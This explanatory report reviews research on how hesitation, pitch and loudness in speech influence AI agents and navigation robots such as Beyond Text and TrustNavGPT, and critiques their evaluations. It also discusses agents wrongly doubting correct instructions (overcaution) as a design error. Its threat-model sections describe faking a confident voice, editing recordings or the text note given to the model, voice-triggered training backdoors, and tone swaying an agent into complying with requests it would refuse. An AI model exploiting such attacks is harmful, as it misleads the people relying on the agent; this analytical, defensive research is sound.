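# How hesitation and tone of voice can mislead AI agents that take spoken instructions

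## What does a voice convey besides words, and how does it reach an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that acts on instructions, for example by booking a table, moving money between accounts or steering a robot down a corridor. Most current agents use a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, to work out what an instruction calls for. Many of them accept speech, which conveys more than words. Pauses, loudness, pitch, pace and emotion give a listener some idea of how sure or hurried the speaker is. These are called paralinguistic cues because they carry meaning apart from the words. Some agents act on them, so a person who can alter the voice may be able to change what the agent does.

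Suppose a stranger in town asks a passer-by the way to a pharmacy. If the passer-by says "turn left at the cafe" at an even pace, with the pitch dropping on the last word, the stranger turns left at the cafe. If the passer-by says it slowly, stops after "left", says "um", and raises the pitch on "cafe" as in a question, most people would hedge, perhaps by asking "are you sure?" or by setting off and checking with somebody else at the corner. That is usually sensible, because people who are unsure do tend to speak differently. But someone who knows the street well may hesitate because they are speaking a second language, and someone who sounds sure may be lying.

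### Pitch, loudness, pace and disfluency

Pitch is how high or low a voice sounds. It depends mainly on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, which phoneticians measure in hertz (Hz), or vibrations per second. Listeners hear differences in pitch as ratios between frequencies, so researchers often give these differences in cents. The step from a frequency f₁ to a frequency f₂ is 1,200 × log₂(f₂/f₁) cents. An octave is 1,200 cents, and neighbouring keys on a piano are 100 cents apart. Raising a 120 Hz voice by 100 cents takes it to about 127 Hz. Intonation is the movement of pitch over a phrase, which may rise or fall at the end.

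Loudness is how strong a sound seems to a listener. Researchers compare the strength of sounds in decibels (dB). The difference between two sound waves of amplitude A₁ and A₂ is 20 × log₁₀(A₂/A₁), so an increase of 6 dB roughly doubles the amplitude. The level at a microphone also depends on how far away the speaker is, so changes within an utterance are more useful than the overall level. Speech rate is the number of syllables per second. Prosody is the pattern of pitch, loudness and timing across an utterance.

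A disfluency is a break in the flow of speech: a filler ("um"), a pause, a repetition ("left, left at the cafe"), a false start or a self-correction ("right, sorry, left"). Researchers count disfluencies and time the pauses in seconds or milliseconds. Disfluencies are hard to class as either words or voice. They are part of how someone speaks, but a typist can write down an "um" or a correction, while a rise in pitch has no ordinary spelling.

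### What people hear as certainty

*Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021) tested how people judge a voice when the words have no meaning. The researchers recorded two-syllable nonsense words that follow French sound patterns, such as "bazin" and "vizou", and used software to vary pitch, loudness and duration at random along each recording. The typical variation was 100 cents in pitch and 1.7 dB in loudness. Twenty French speakers each heard 880 pairs, with the same voice and nonsense word in both versions, and chose the version that sounded more certain. In another session a week apart, they chose the version that sounded more like a lie. The researchers then used a method called reverse correlation, which subtracts the average of the rejected recordings from the average of the chosen ones to give a profile of what the listener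 was responding to.

The profiles for certainty and honesty were nearly the same. Voices sounded doubtful or dishonest when the pitch rose towards the end, when the beginning of the word was weak, when speech was slow, and when pitch and pace varied a lot. Across the two sessions, listeners sorted the same pair the same way 61.4% of the time, against 50% by chance. Even within a single session, when the researchers secretly repeated pairs, listeners agreed with themselves only 66% to 70% of the time.

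Goupil and colleagues then applied these profiles to recordings and played them to new listeners. Of 20 French speakers who rated certainty, 17 gave clearly higher ratings to the "reliable" profile and none gave lower ones. Groups of 22 English and 21 Spanish speakers with no exposure to French responded in the same way, which suggests that the pattern comes from the physical effects of mental effort on the voice rather than from a habit of one language. These results come from two recorded voices and isolated nonsense words, so they do not show whether the pattern holds in real sentences or for native speakers of languages such as Mandarin, where pitch also distinguishes words.

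Listeners' beliefs about a speaker's motives can change how they interpret the same voice. Another 20 people heard the same recordings but believed that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight of them took the doubtful profile as a sign of lying. Seven instead suspected the speakers who sounded sure, apparently because they expected a bluffer to sound confident.

*Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021) reviews a 2017 study in which Xiaoming Jiang and Marc Pell, at McGill University in Montreal, asked people to speak confidently or unconfidently, measured the recordings and played them to listeners. The confident speakers were louder, faster and lower in pitch, and listeners heard them as more confident. Jiang and Pell's 2014 study used six professional actors or public speakers and over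 3,600 recorded expressions. By Jiang's account, 60 listeners gave average confidence ratings of 2.3 to unconfident voices, 3.5 to nearly confident ones and 4.5 to confident ones. Neutral voices scored 4.0, so plain speech already sounds fairly confident.

In the 2014 recordings, however, the confident voices were quieter than the unconfident ones, so overall loudness is an unreliable cue. Goupil and colleagues offer a reason. In their data, average loudness did not predict judgments, but where the loudness fell within the word did.

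Findings on average pitch also conflict. Goupil and colleagues found that it had no reliable effect once they varied the other cues independently. The psychologist Joshua Guyer and his co-workers did find an effect in *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* (2018), which reports three experiments on persuasion. In the first, 394 people heard a message at a fast or slow pace, with falling or rising intonation, and both differences changed how confident the speaker seemed. In the other two, with 412 and 397 people, the researchers raised or lowered the speaker's pitch, and the lowered voice sounded more confident and was more persuasive.

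These were matched-text tests, which keep the words fixed and change only how they are spoken. They also varied how hard people were thinking. Guyer and colleagues' review describes an experiment on vocal pitch in which some participants had to hold an eight-digit number in memory while they listened. The confident voice acted as a shortcut for them and changed their opinion directly. Participants who had no distraction and felt personally responsible thought the message over, but the confident voice still swayed their opinion by making their thoughts about the message more favourable.

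The two findings on pitch may be compatible. Goupil and colleagues suggest that average pitch matters for lasting traits such as dominance, while changes in pitch matter for how sure someone is at the moment. Guyer's experiments shifted the pitch of a whole message, which could have made the speaker seem dominant and therefore confident. The distinction matters for anyone building an agent, because an agent that took a high voice as a sign of doubt would underestimate the confidence of people with naturally high voices, including most women.

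Guyer (2016), in *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion*, compared four speaking speeds, from extremely slow to extremely fast, and confirmed that perceived confidence does not change in a straight line with speed. Sounding confident does not always make a speaker more persuasive either. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, found that when listeners were giving a message a moderate amount of thought, falling intonation helped only under certain circumstances.

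Doubt in a speaker's voice affects how listeners act as well as how they rate the speaker. In a 2020 study by Caballero and Pell, listed by McGill University, 30 English-speaking Canadians played a game in which they decided how many tokens to entrust to a partner. They gave fewer tokens to partners who sounded doubtful, and also fewer to partners with a foreign accent. Sixty native speakers of French or Spanish who played the game in English did the same.

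The cues deserve some of this attention, because a person or machine that ignored them would lose information. Guyer and colleagues recount an older experiment by Brennan and Williams in which people answering trivia questions aloud used rising intonation twice as often as falling intonation when their answer was wrong. *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners* covers 2,428 statements by witnesses. Those in which the witness reported complete confidence were faster and louder, with shorter pauses and lower pitch.

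### Sounding sure, or unsure, on purpose

All this information is useful only when speakers aren't deliberately controlling it. *Voice Persuades* (2019) reports four experiments in which speakers changed their voices to persuade listeners. Listeners could often detect the attempt, but it still worked because the speakers sounded more confident without sounding less sincere. Together with the poker result, this suggests that noticing an attempt to persuade does little to protect people, and that they need a specific reason to suspect a bluff.

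Machines can also produce these cues. In *Synthesising Uncertainty*, Székely, Mendelson and Gustafson (2017) built a synthetic voice from recordings of spontaneous conversation, with adjustable vocal effort, fillers and drawn-out words. Listeners heard more uncertainty when the voice used less effort, added fillers or stretched function words (small grammatical words such as "the" or "of"). The cues interacted, so a designer could not predict how uncertain the voice would sound by adding up their separate effects. An earlier paper, *Cues for hesitation in speech synthesis* (Carlson, Gustafson and Strangert, 2006), started from the finding that speech sounds hesitant because of the total time added, whether by a pause or by lengthening the sound before it.

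Small changes in speech can affect how confident a speaker sounds. In *Where's the uh, hesitation*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) synthesised eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version", in 27 variants each. The variants combined three filler conditions (no "uh", an "uh" at the start or an "uh" in the middle), three average pitches (about 107, 122 and 147 Hz) and three speeds (3.24, 3.57 and 3.84 syllables per second). Thirty-four listeners rated each one on a scale from "very hesitant" to "very confident". They rated fast, low speech with no filler as the most confident, and slow, high speech with an "uh" in the middle as the least. The filler had a much larger effect than pitch or speed, but listeners also rated the slow and fast versions differently, though their speeds differed by only 0.6 syllables per second.

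These experiments show that a speaker or a program can control how certain a voice sounds to people. Whether the same voice would influence an AI agent depends first on whether the cue reaches the agent.

### Three routes from sound to action

Voice agents differ in what they pass to the language model. The table shows what happens to the hesitant "turn left at the cafe" in each design.

| Type of agent | What the language model receives | What it keeps | What it loses |
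|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript-only agent | The text "Turn left at the cafe" | The words, plus any fillers that the speech recogniser writes down | Pitch, loudness, pace and the length of pauses |
| Cue-reading agent | The same text, plus a written note such as "slow speech, pitch rises on 'cafe'" | The words and the cues that the designers chose to measure | Cues that nobody measured, and the finer detail of the rest |
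| Audio language model | A string of numbers that encodes the sound itself | Potentially every cue | Whatever the encoding compresses away |

In a transcript-only agent, speech recognition software turns the sound into text, and the language model receives only that text. Any doubt that the speaker expresses only through tone of voice is lost. For *Beyond Text*, Sun, Meng and colleagues (2024) collected 500 spoken route directions from twenty volunteers. In 215 of them, the voice sounded unsure but the transcript did not show it. The volunteers were recording for a collection about hesitant speech, so 43% is not an estimate for everyday conversation, but it does show that speakers can easily sound unsure without the transcript showing it.

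Silence can still affect an agent that receives only a transcript. Before acting, any voice agent has to decide when the speaker has finished, and a common rule is to wait for a silence of a certain length. A pause can therefore determine where the transcript ends, even though the pause never appears in it.

A cue-reading agent measures the voice separately and adds the result to the transcript in writing, as the navigation robots Beyond Text and TrustNavGPT do. *Beyond Silent Letters* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system that labels emotions does this. The software measures speaking rate and the average and variation of volume and pitch. It sorts each value into a class such as "low" or "very high", comparing it with the speaker's usual voice where possible, and turns the classes into a phrase. An optional step adds an interpretation from a table that the researchers wrote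 by hand. For slow talking, the interpretation is "possibly suggesting thoughtfulness, hesitation, or calmness". An agent deciding whether to trust a direction would need to know which of these three quite different reasons applied.

An audio language model takes in sound without relying on a transcript. Typically, a network called the encoder converts short slices of sound into lists of numbers, and another component converts these into the form that the language model uses for words. In the versions that Wu and colleagues built for comparison, the encoder produced 50 lists per second, which they reduced to 10, so each list covered a tenth of a second. A half-second pause would fill five lists. The model may not use those five, because how much it responds to pauses depends on its training.

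On a set of acted conversations recorded in a studio, Wu and colleagues found that written descriptions of the voice helped a language model label six emotions more than the encoded sound did. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the model scored 70.1 from the words alone, 72.6 with the written descriptions and between 70.2 and 70.6 with the encoded sound. On dialogue from the television series *Friends*, which has laughter and overlapping voices, the written descriptions added almost nothing (67.6 against 67.4). The model was labelling emotions in these tests, and nobody was giving it instructions. The team also attached the sound encoders to models trained on text, so the results are a poor guide to models that learn from large amounts of speech. They do suggest that the benefit from vocal cues can be small and that it shrinks in noisy recordings.

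### Who might attack

This report separates four kinds of attacker because they need different access and reach different agents. Researchers who test attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants.

A speaker can try to deceive an agent without any equipment, by giving a wrong instruction in a confident voice or a correct one in a doubtful voice so that the agent disregards it. If the agent receives only a transcript, the tone has no effect and only false words can mislead it. Experiments on persuasion provide good evidence that people can fake these tones convincingly, but the listeners in those experiments were human.

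Someone with a recording can also play back a real instruction at the wrong moment, or keep the words and change the delivery by flattening a rise in pitch, slowing a phrase or inserting a second of silence. An operator who later read the transcript would still see the right words. The closest measurement again comes from human listeners. Goupil and colleagues had resynthesised all their recordings, and only 3 of their 115 listeners remarked unprompted that the voices were not natural. The sounds were very short, and nobody had asked the listeners to look for tampering, so this is weak evidence about whether a person on guard would notice and no evidence about whether detection software would.

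An attacker with access to the software could edit the text between the recogniser and the language model. Changing "left" to "right" would work whether the agent uses only the transcript or also reads vocal cues. An agent that reads cues has an extra weak point because it receives its description of the voice as text. An attacker could replace "the speaker sounds hesitant" with "the speaker sounds certain" without changing the audio. This possibility is inferred from the design; the attack that Sun and colleagues tried on their own system altered the text given to the model. An audio language model that uses no transcript would not be open to this kind of edit, because it receives no written description of the voice.

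The remaining attacker tampers with training data before anyone speaks to the agent. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal later triggers. In a model that learns from sound, that signal could be a way of speaking.

### Which wrong actions can follow

An agent that judges an instruction's reliability by the speaker's voice can make two opposite errors. It can distrust a correct instruction because the voice sounds unsure (false doubt), or follow a wrong one because the voice sounds sure (false trust). Both can happen without an attacker, and designers have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

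Suppose an agent hears 100 spoken directions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and that 16 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones sound hesitant. If the agent checks every hesitant direction, it catches 12 of the 20 errors, makes 16 needless checks, and follows the 8 wrong directions that sounded firm. That is worthwhile if a check takes only one extra question. But if a liar gives all 20 wrong directions in a firm voice, the agent catches none of them and still makes 16 needless checks on honest people, so it would do better to ignore the voice.

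Hesitation is evidence of uncertainty when speakers have no reason to mislead, but a firm voice is much less reliable when someone gains from the agent's mistake. Seven of the twenty listeners in the poker study seem to have concluded roughly this. They knew that bluffing was likely, but an agent knows this only if its designers tell it or the situation makes it clear.

Acting before the speaker has finished is a different kind of error, because it can happen even if the agent doesn't judge how certain the speaker is. For example, somebody might say "turn left at the cafe", pause to picture the street, and add "no, sorry, at the bank". If the agent treats the pause as the end, it will follow a complete, plausible instruction and go the wrong way. People who pause a lot run this risk every time they speak. An attacker could cause the same error by editing a recording to insert silence before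 the correction.

Finally, an agent may comply with a request that it should refuse. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime, even when the speaker means exactly what they say and is sure of it. An agent might refuse a request spoken in a flat voice but comply when the same words sound frightened, commanding or soothing. This difference could arise only in an agent that receives some information about the voice, because a transcript-only agent would receive identical text in both cases.

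## How does a robot turn hesitation, loudness and pitch into a choice of action?

A cue-reading agent is the easiest of the three designs to follow from sound to action, because everything it learns about the voice goes into a written note. Two prototypes from 2024, Beyond Text and TrustNavGPT, use such a note to decide whether a robot should trust spoken directions. Xingpeng Sun, Aniket Bera and colleagues at Purdue University built both. In each, a robot in an unfamiliar place asks a person the way. Beyond Text only chooses the robot's next action, while TrustNavGPT also moves the robot.

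### From the recording to a written note

Whisper, an open-source speech recogniser, first transcribes the speech. Sun and colleagues use a small version with 244 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which finishes a clip within a second. Speech recognisers tend to leave out fillers, so they give Whisper a made-up sample of speech full of "umm", "hmm" and "like" to encourage it to write in the same style. The fillers matter because the language model will treat them as evidence of doubt, as it will self-corrections and hedges such as "probably". It is uncertain how many fillers end up in the transcript. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) warns that filler counts taken from automatic transcripts may be unreliable, and relies on direct measurements of timing, pitch, loudness and voice quality.

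A second program measures the voice. It cuts the recording into one-second windows and calculates the average loudness and the pitch of each, ignoring the first and last three seconds to keep out recording noise. It then finds the window whose loudness differs most from that of the window before, and reports its time if the difference exceeds 0.03. It does the same for pitch, with a threshold of 300 Hz. Half a minute of speech therefore yields at most one time for loudness and one for pitch.

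These rules are crude. Goupil's listeners responded to pitch changes of around 100 cents, but a 120 Hz voice has to jump to 420 Hz to cross the threshold, a rise of nearly 2,200 cents, or almost two octaves. Being unsure of a turning rarely raises a person's pitch that much from one second to the next, so the program may often be reacting to noise or pitch-measurement errors. People with high voices should also set it off more easily, because the threshold is fixed in hertz and a 220 Hz voice crosses it with a rise of about 1,500 cents.

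The program checks only the size of the change, not its direction, but the note describes every large change in loudness as a "decrease". The language model would therefore receive the same description of loudness whether a speaker raised their voice to stress a turning or trailed off.

The third measurement is duration. The software splits the transcript into short instructions and times each one. It uses forced alignment to match the words to moments in the recording, which also shows which instruction each change in loudness or pitch fell in. Sun and colleagues describe flagging only instructions that take much longer than the rest, but the notes printed in their paper list every duration and leave the language model to identify the long ones.

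### From the note to one of five actions

The robot uses two language models to choose an action. GPT-4 receives the transcript, the note on the voice and three worked examples: one with doubt in the words, one with doubt in the voice and one with both. Its instructions include a warning that the person's answer may be untrustworthy. It writes brief reasoning and five possible next steps, labelled A to E. Option A always repeats the directions without the hedges, so choosing it means following them as told. Option E is always to ask someone else nearby. GPT-4 makes up options B to D, and at least one of them usually has the robot follow part of the route and then ask.

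GPT-3.5 then takes all of this as input and picks a letter. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability, and the robot uses the most probable of the five letters. Sun and colleagues chose letters rather than full sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length. If every word had a probability of 0.8, a ten-word answer would score 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and a twenty-word answer only 0.01, even if it were the better plan. They also add the same large bonus to all five letters' scores, which makes the model answer with one of them without changing their order.

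Besides checking which letter wins, the team scores how close the model's five probabilities come to human judgment. Let ρ be the model's probabilities and ρ* the human ones. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(ρ, ρ*) = Σ ρ(j) × ln(ρ(j) / ρ*(j)), added up over the five options j.

The KL divergence is zero when the model's probabilities and the human probabilities are identical, and it grows as they move apart. The confidence score is the reciprocal of this divergence, C(ρ) = 1 / KL(ρ, ρ*). Suppose the human probabilities are 60% for option B and 10% for each of the others. A model that gives 60% to A and 10% to each of the others has a divergence of about 0.90 and a score of 1.1. A model that gives 50% to B, 20% to A and 10% to each of the others has a divergence of about 0.047 and a score of 21. Despite its name, the confidence score measures agreement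 with people, so a model that was very sure of the wrong option would score badly.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TrustNavGPT*, report average scores of 0.78 from the transcript alone, 0.95 with reasoning and 1.14 with vocal cues. They assign the human choice a probability of 100% and the other options zero, which makes the formula above divide by zero. If they compared the two sets of probabilities in the opposite order, the score becomes 1 / (−ln p), where p is the model's probability for the human choice. A score of 0.78 would then mean a p of about 28%, and 1.14 about 41%. However, their breakdown by cue gives the same full system a score of only 0.82, so these figures deserve little weight.

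### Directions from the mail office to the cafeteria

One printed example shows the whole process. A speaker explains how to get from a mail office to a cafeteria, and nothing in the wording suggests doubt. The table lists the timings the robot's software found. The pace in words per second comes from the printed transcript, not from the robot's note.

| Part of the directions | Time in the clip (s) | Length (s) | Words per second | Change in the note |
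|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the mail office | 0.00–4.88 | 4.88 | 1.2 | |
| Go straight | 4.88–8.68 | 3.80 | 1.1 | |
| Reach the auditorium | 8.68–11.04 | 2.36 | 3.4 | |
| Turn left | 11.04–12.48 | 1.44 | 3.5 | |
| Go straight again | 12.48–15.68 | 3.20 | 1.9 | |
| Take the first right turn | 15.68–22.56 | 6.88 | 1.3 | Loudness, at 17 s |
| Go straight once more | 22.56–28.60 | 6.04 | 1.3 | Pitch, at 23 s |
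| See the cafeteria | 28.60–34.64 | 6.04 | 0.8 | |

Given only the transcript, the model chooses A, in which the robot follows the directions. When GPT-4 adds reasoning about the words, it picks out only "so" and "just" and treats them as harmless, and the choice is still A. With the note on the voice, GPT-4's reasoning links the loudness change to the right turn and the pitch change to the stretch after it. It adds that the right turn and the final phrase took a long time to say, and concludes that the speaker is unsure of this part. The model then chooses B, in which the robot follows the directions through the first right turn and then asks someone.

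The vocal note clearly changed the action, but the reasoning behind the change is weaker than it looks. The software labels each change with the end time of its one-second window, so "23 seconds" refers to the sound between 22 and 23 seconds. The right-turn instruction takes up more than half of that second, but GPT-4 assigned the change to the next instruction. Duration is also a poor measure of hesitation when phrases differ in length. The right turn took the longest to say partly because it has nine words. The speaker took longer per word on three other parts, including the opening, which gives no reason to suspect that they didn't know the way.

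Option B also has the robot make the doubtful turn before it asks for help, so if the speaker was wrong about the turn, the robot will be in the wrong corridor when it asks. In option C the robot turns right at the auditorium, where the speaker said left, and in option D it takes the second right turn instead of the first. Nothing in the speaker's words or voice supports either route. Rejecting option A is therefore not always cautious, because the robot may take one of these routes instead.

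### How often the choice matched a person's

Sun and colleagues tested Beyond Text on their 500 recordings, which they published as the Disfluent Navigational Instruction Audio Dataset (DNIA). No robot moved in this test. The volunteers, some of them not native speakers of English, had given directions for getting around inside buildings they had visited. In 285 clips the words themselves express doubt, through hedges, fillers or self-corrections, while in the other 215 only the voice sounds unsure. Twenty other people listened to the clips and chose the best of the five options, with up to a minute for each clip. They chose A for 66 clips, B for 154, C for 95, D for 96 and E for 89.

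The measure of success was how often the model chose the same letter as the listener.

| What GPT-3.5 received | All clips | Doubt in the words | Doubt only in the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 22.16% | 21.75% | 22.79% |
| Transcript and reasoning | 49.30% | 58.60% | 36.74% |
| Transcript, reasoning and vocal cues | 70.46% | 68.77% | 72.56% |

Reasoning about the words helped mostly with clips where the wording expressed doubt, while vocal cues helped mostly where only the voice did. This is what one would expect if the cues carried real information. The vocal cues added matches on about 106 clips, 77 of them in the voice-only group, even though that group is the smaller of the two.

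The transcript-only system matched the listener only 22.16% of the time, though. Guessing at random among the five options would match 20% of the time, and answering B every time would match 30.8%. The system chose A for 220 clips, while the listeners chose it for 66. The full system's 48-point gain over the transcript-only system therefore reflects this weak baseline as much as the value of listening to the voice. The fairer comparison is with the version that also had reasoning, which the full system beat by 21 points.

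The full system made the opposite error, choosing A (following the directions) for only 15 clips, while listeners chose it for 66. Even if the listeners agreed with all 15 choices, that leaves at least 51 clips in which a person would have followed the directions and the system would not, or at least a third of its roughly 148 mismatches. These cases resemble false doubt, but that term strictly applies only when the directions are correct, and the listeners were judging how the speaker came across.

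A larger gap in the test is that the dataset has no clips of people who sound sure. Every speaker shows doubt in words or voice, so a system that doubted everybody would do well. In an office where nine people out of ten know the way and say so plainly, a robot's usefulness would depend on how often it accepted those nine people's directions without suspicion. These 500 clips can't be used to measure that. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that gender, accent and culture may affect how vocal signals come across, and that a distracted speaker may sound like an unsure one. They recommend the method for less sensitive situations.

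The human answers are also an imperfect standard. The published counts amount to one choice per clip, so we can't tell how often two listeners would have agreed. Goupil's listeners often contradicted themselves, even with only two answers to choose from. Agreement of 100% is probably out of reach, and 70% may be closer to the practical limit than it seems.

### Which cues made the difference

Sun and colleagues ran the system with every combination of the three cues, with and without GPT-4's reasoning, to find out what each cue contributed.

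| Vocal cues in the note | Match without reasoning | Match with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.16% | 49.30% |
| Pitch | 38.52% | 61.68% |
| Loudness | 42.31% | 63.07% |
| Duration | 34.33% | 60.88% |
| Pitch and loudness | 40.32% | 67.47% |
| Pitch and duration | 37.52% | 64.87% |
| Loudness and duration | 40.72% | 65.47% |
| All three | 36.93% | 70.46% |

With reasoning, any one cue adds 12 to 14 points, and the other two together add only another 7 to 10. Without reasoning, extra cues lower performance, from 42.31% with loudness alone to 36.93% with all three. Sun and colleagues suggest that several cues at once overwhelm a model that has no reasoning to connect them with doubt. The best results therefore depend on GPT-4 explaining in words what the numbers mean. The model that makes the final choice reads this explanation along with the measurements, so a mistake in the explanation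 would reach it too.

Oddly, three such different cues improve results by almost the same amount on their own. One explanation is that each cue picks up doubt, and they overlap because unsure speakers slow down, go quiet and raise their pitch together. Another is that any note about the voice, regardless of content, makes the model more likely to treat the instruction as uncertain, which would be enough to improve results on a dataset of unsure speakers. Giving the model the same notes with the times shuffled, or notes from a different clip, would distinguish between these explanations. If the match stayed near 70%, the content of the notes would hardly matter. The published comparisons add and remove cues but do not include this control.

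The threshold test also suggests that the results are sensitive to the thresholds chosen. With the loudness threshold at 0.03 and the pitch threshold at 300 Hz, the system matched listeners 70.4% of the time. Raising only the loudness threshold to 0.05 reduced this to 61.4%, and raising only the pitch threshold to 500 Hz reduced it to 61.6%. Raising both gave 60.2%, about the same as the 60.88% from duration alone. At those settings loudness and pitch seem to have contributed nothing, presumably because few clips contained changes large enough to count. The main result uses the setting that scored best of the four on the same 500 clips, though Sun and colleagues interpret the test as a sign of robustness because all four settings beat the versions without cues. A different microphone or a noisier corridor could easily shift loudness by as much as the gap between the two loudness thresholds.

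Other language models gained less from the full method. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, rose from 43.11% with the transcript to 65.27% with the full method. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rose 11 points, from 57.88% to 69.06%. The range of 22 to 48 points in the abstract includes Gemini and GPT-3.5 but not text-davinci-003. These gains also combine the effects of reasoning and the vocal cues, so the part due to the voice could be even smaller.

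On the 215 clips where the words show no doubt, text-davinci-003 matched the listeners 57.67% of the time from the transcript alone, so it can't have been responding to hesitation in the voice. Perhaps the warning in the prompt led it to favor options that involved asking for help, which listeners often chose too. Much stronger models have since replaced all four language models in these experiments, including GPT-4, and no published run shows how much the cues would help a current model.

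### What TrustNavGPT does once it doubts the speaker

The method in Beyond Text ends with a choice of action, such as "go as far as the auditorium, then ask". Other robots handle doubt by asking the speaker to clarify. Sun and colleagues wanted a robot that could manage without repeated questions, since a first-time visitor to a theme park may have no better answer to give. TrustNavGPT uses the same voice analysis and also lets the robot look around.

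The robot follows the directions up to the doubtful point. There it looks left, right and ahead, and object-recognition software lists what it sees in each direction. The language model then predicts which direction is likely to lead to the target. If the robot is looking for a remote control and sees a television on the right, it goes right, even if the speaker said left. If it sees too few objects for a prediction, it asks a person. Ready-made functions for moving, turning and judging distance convert the decision into motion.

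This makes wrongly doubting the speaker more harmful than in Beyond Text, where the robot loses only a little time by asking somebody else. A robot that prefers its own guess may abandon correct directions and search the wrong place, since a remote control is not always near the television.

The team tested TrustNavGPT with a simulated wheeled robot in ten indoor environments from RoboTHOR, a set of virtual apartments. In each test, the robot heard one set of directions to an object, with doubt in either the words or the voice. The team compared TrustNavGPT with random search, two stripped-down versions of the system, and LM-Nav, an earlier system that steers by the landmarks a language model finds in written directions.

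| System | Success, doubt in the words | Success, doubt only in the voice | Distance travelled (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 25% | 25% | 31.6 |
| LM-Nav | 25% | 25% | 5.3 |
| TrustNavGPT without vocal cues | 25% | 50% | 4.5 and 6.0 |
| TrustNavGPT without vision | 75% | 50% | 6.4 and 6.8 |
| TrustNavGPT | 80% | 80% | 10.2 and 9.9 |

A success rate of 80% is far better than 25%, but the trial was very small. If 80% means 8 successes in 10 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. Ten attempts can't produce a rate of 25%, so at least some systems must have had more attempts than there were environments. With 16 successes in 20 attempts, the range would still be 58% to 92%, and the 75% and 80% in the first column would differ by one success.

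The breakdown is also puzzling, because removing the vocal cues ought to hurt most when the voice is the only sign of doubt. It lowered success by 30 points in that case, and by 55 points when the words also expressed doubt. The text of the paper gives yet another figure, 27.5%, for the version without vocal cues. With so few runs, the pattern may be chance, but the trial is then poor evidence of how much the voice contributed. It is better evidence that looking around helps, at least when only the voice sounds unsure, since vision raised success from 50% to 80% in that case.

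TrustNavGPT's higher success rate came with longer journeys. A common measure of efficiency scores each successful run as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, scores each failure as zero, and averages the results. TrustNavGPT scored 32% to 35%. It succeeded 80% of the time, so in its successful runs the shortest route was on average about 40% to 44% as long as the route it took.

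As in DNIA, all the test directions had some sign of doubt, so the trial included no confident speakers. Most of the directions also seem to have been misleading or incomplete, and LM-Nav, which assumes directions are correct, did no better than random search. Under these conditions, doubting the speaker nearly always helps. The trial did not separate hesitant speakers who were right from those who were wrong.

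Sun and colleagues also describe one real-world run, in which a robot looked for a Starbucks. The speaker told it to turn left at a traffic light and then, at a hotel, to make "a uhhh...maybe a left turn". The robot stopped to check each direction, recognised a drive-through sign on its right, and correctly turned right. The run illustrates the method well, but "uhhh" and "maybe" would both appear in a transcript, so a robot given only the text could also have treated the instruction as uncertain.

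### Robots that listen to tone since 2024

Later robots have mostly moved from written notes to models that take in the sound itself. Beyond Text and TrustNavGPT use the voice to judge whether the speaker knows the way, while the newer systems tend to use it to work out what the speaker feels or wants. The humanoid robot framework in *Bridging Speech, Emotion, and Motion* (2026) is the closest to the older design. Its speech software recognises emotion as well as words before the robot chooses its reply, facial expression and movements. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026) replaces the separate steps with a speech-to-speech model that can process intonation and trigger the robot's functions. *VLAS* (2025) passes encoded speech straight to the model that controls a robot arm and adds a voiceprint so that the robot can tell who is speaking.

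Two of the newer projects measured whether a robot acts correctly when tone matters. *RoboOmni* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot model on about 141,000 episodes, about 9,300 of them with an emotional cue to what a person wants. In one, a boy who has been offered orange juice or Coke says "Hmm… orange juice" in a negative tone, and the robot should offer him the Coke. On simulated tasks of this kind, with synthetic speech, the robot succeeded 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the type of task. The best competing system, which received a transcript, succeeded 5% to 50% of the time.

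That gap is too large for tone alone to explain. The other models also had to infer an unstated wish from a family conversation, a task RoboOmni had trained on extensively. When ten volunteers gave direct commands in their own voices, RoboOmni succeeded 76.6% of the time and the best transcript-based model 73.8%. The emotional examples also often contain a verbal hint, such as "hmm" or "ugh", so they don't test changes in tone with the wording kept the same.

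RoboOmni usually checks its guess before acting. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, a girl at a hot-pot meal says "these dumplings?" without enthusiasm. The robot remarks that she doesn't seem fond of them, offers to add a fish ball, and does so once she agrees. Because it asked first, misreading her tone would only have led to an unnecessary question.

*Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cleanest test. Its system, HEAR, feeds continuous sound to the model that controls a robot. In one simulated task, the robot picks up one of two identical bottles and hears a person say "yes". A firm "Yes!" means it has the right bottle, and a questioning "Yes?" means it should switch to the other. Only the intonation differs, so this is a matched-text test in which the result is a physical action.

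HEAR succeeded in 89 of 100 trials. A rival robot model, π0.5, succeeded in 48 without any sound, 70 with a transcript, and 73 with a picture of the sound wave. If both tones were equally common, a robot that read only the word "yes" should have succeeded in about half of the trials, not 70. Nie and colleagues describe the two transcripts as nearly identical, so their punctuation may have differed. The speech recogniser may have sometimes written a question mark after a "yes" spoken with a rising tone, which would have given even a transcript-only robot some information about tone.

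## Has anyone attacked a robot that listens for doubt?

Researchers have attacked such a robot, but only by changing its text. For Beyond Text, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 replace unsure wording in the transcripts with confident wording. They left the voice measurements unchanged and checked how often the robot still chose the same action as a human listener. Nobody seems to have tested such a robot by keeping the words and faking the voice, so for now the effect of a faked voice can only be inferred from the published design.

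### Taking "probably" out of the directions

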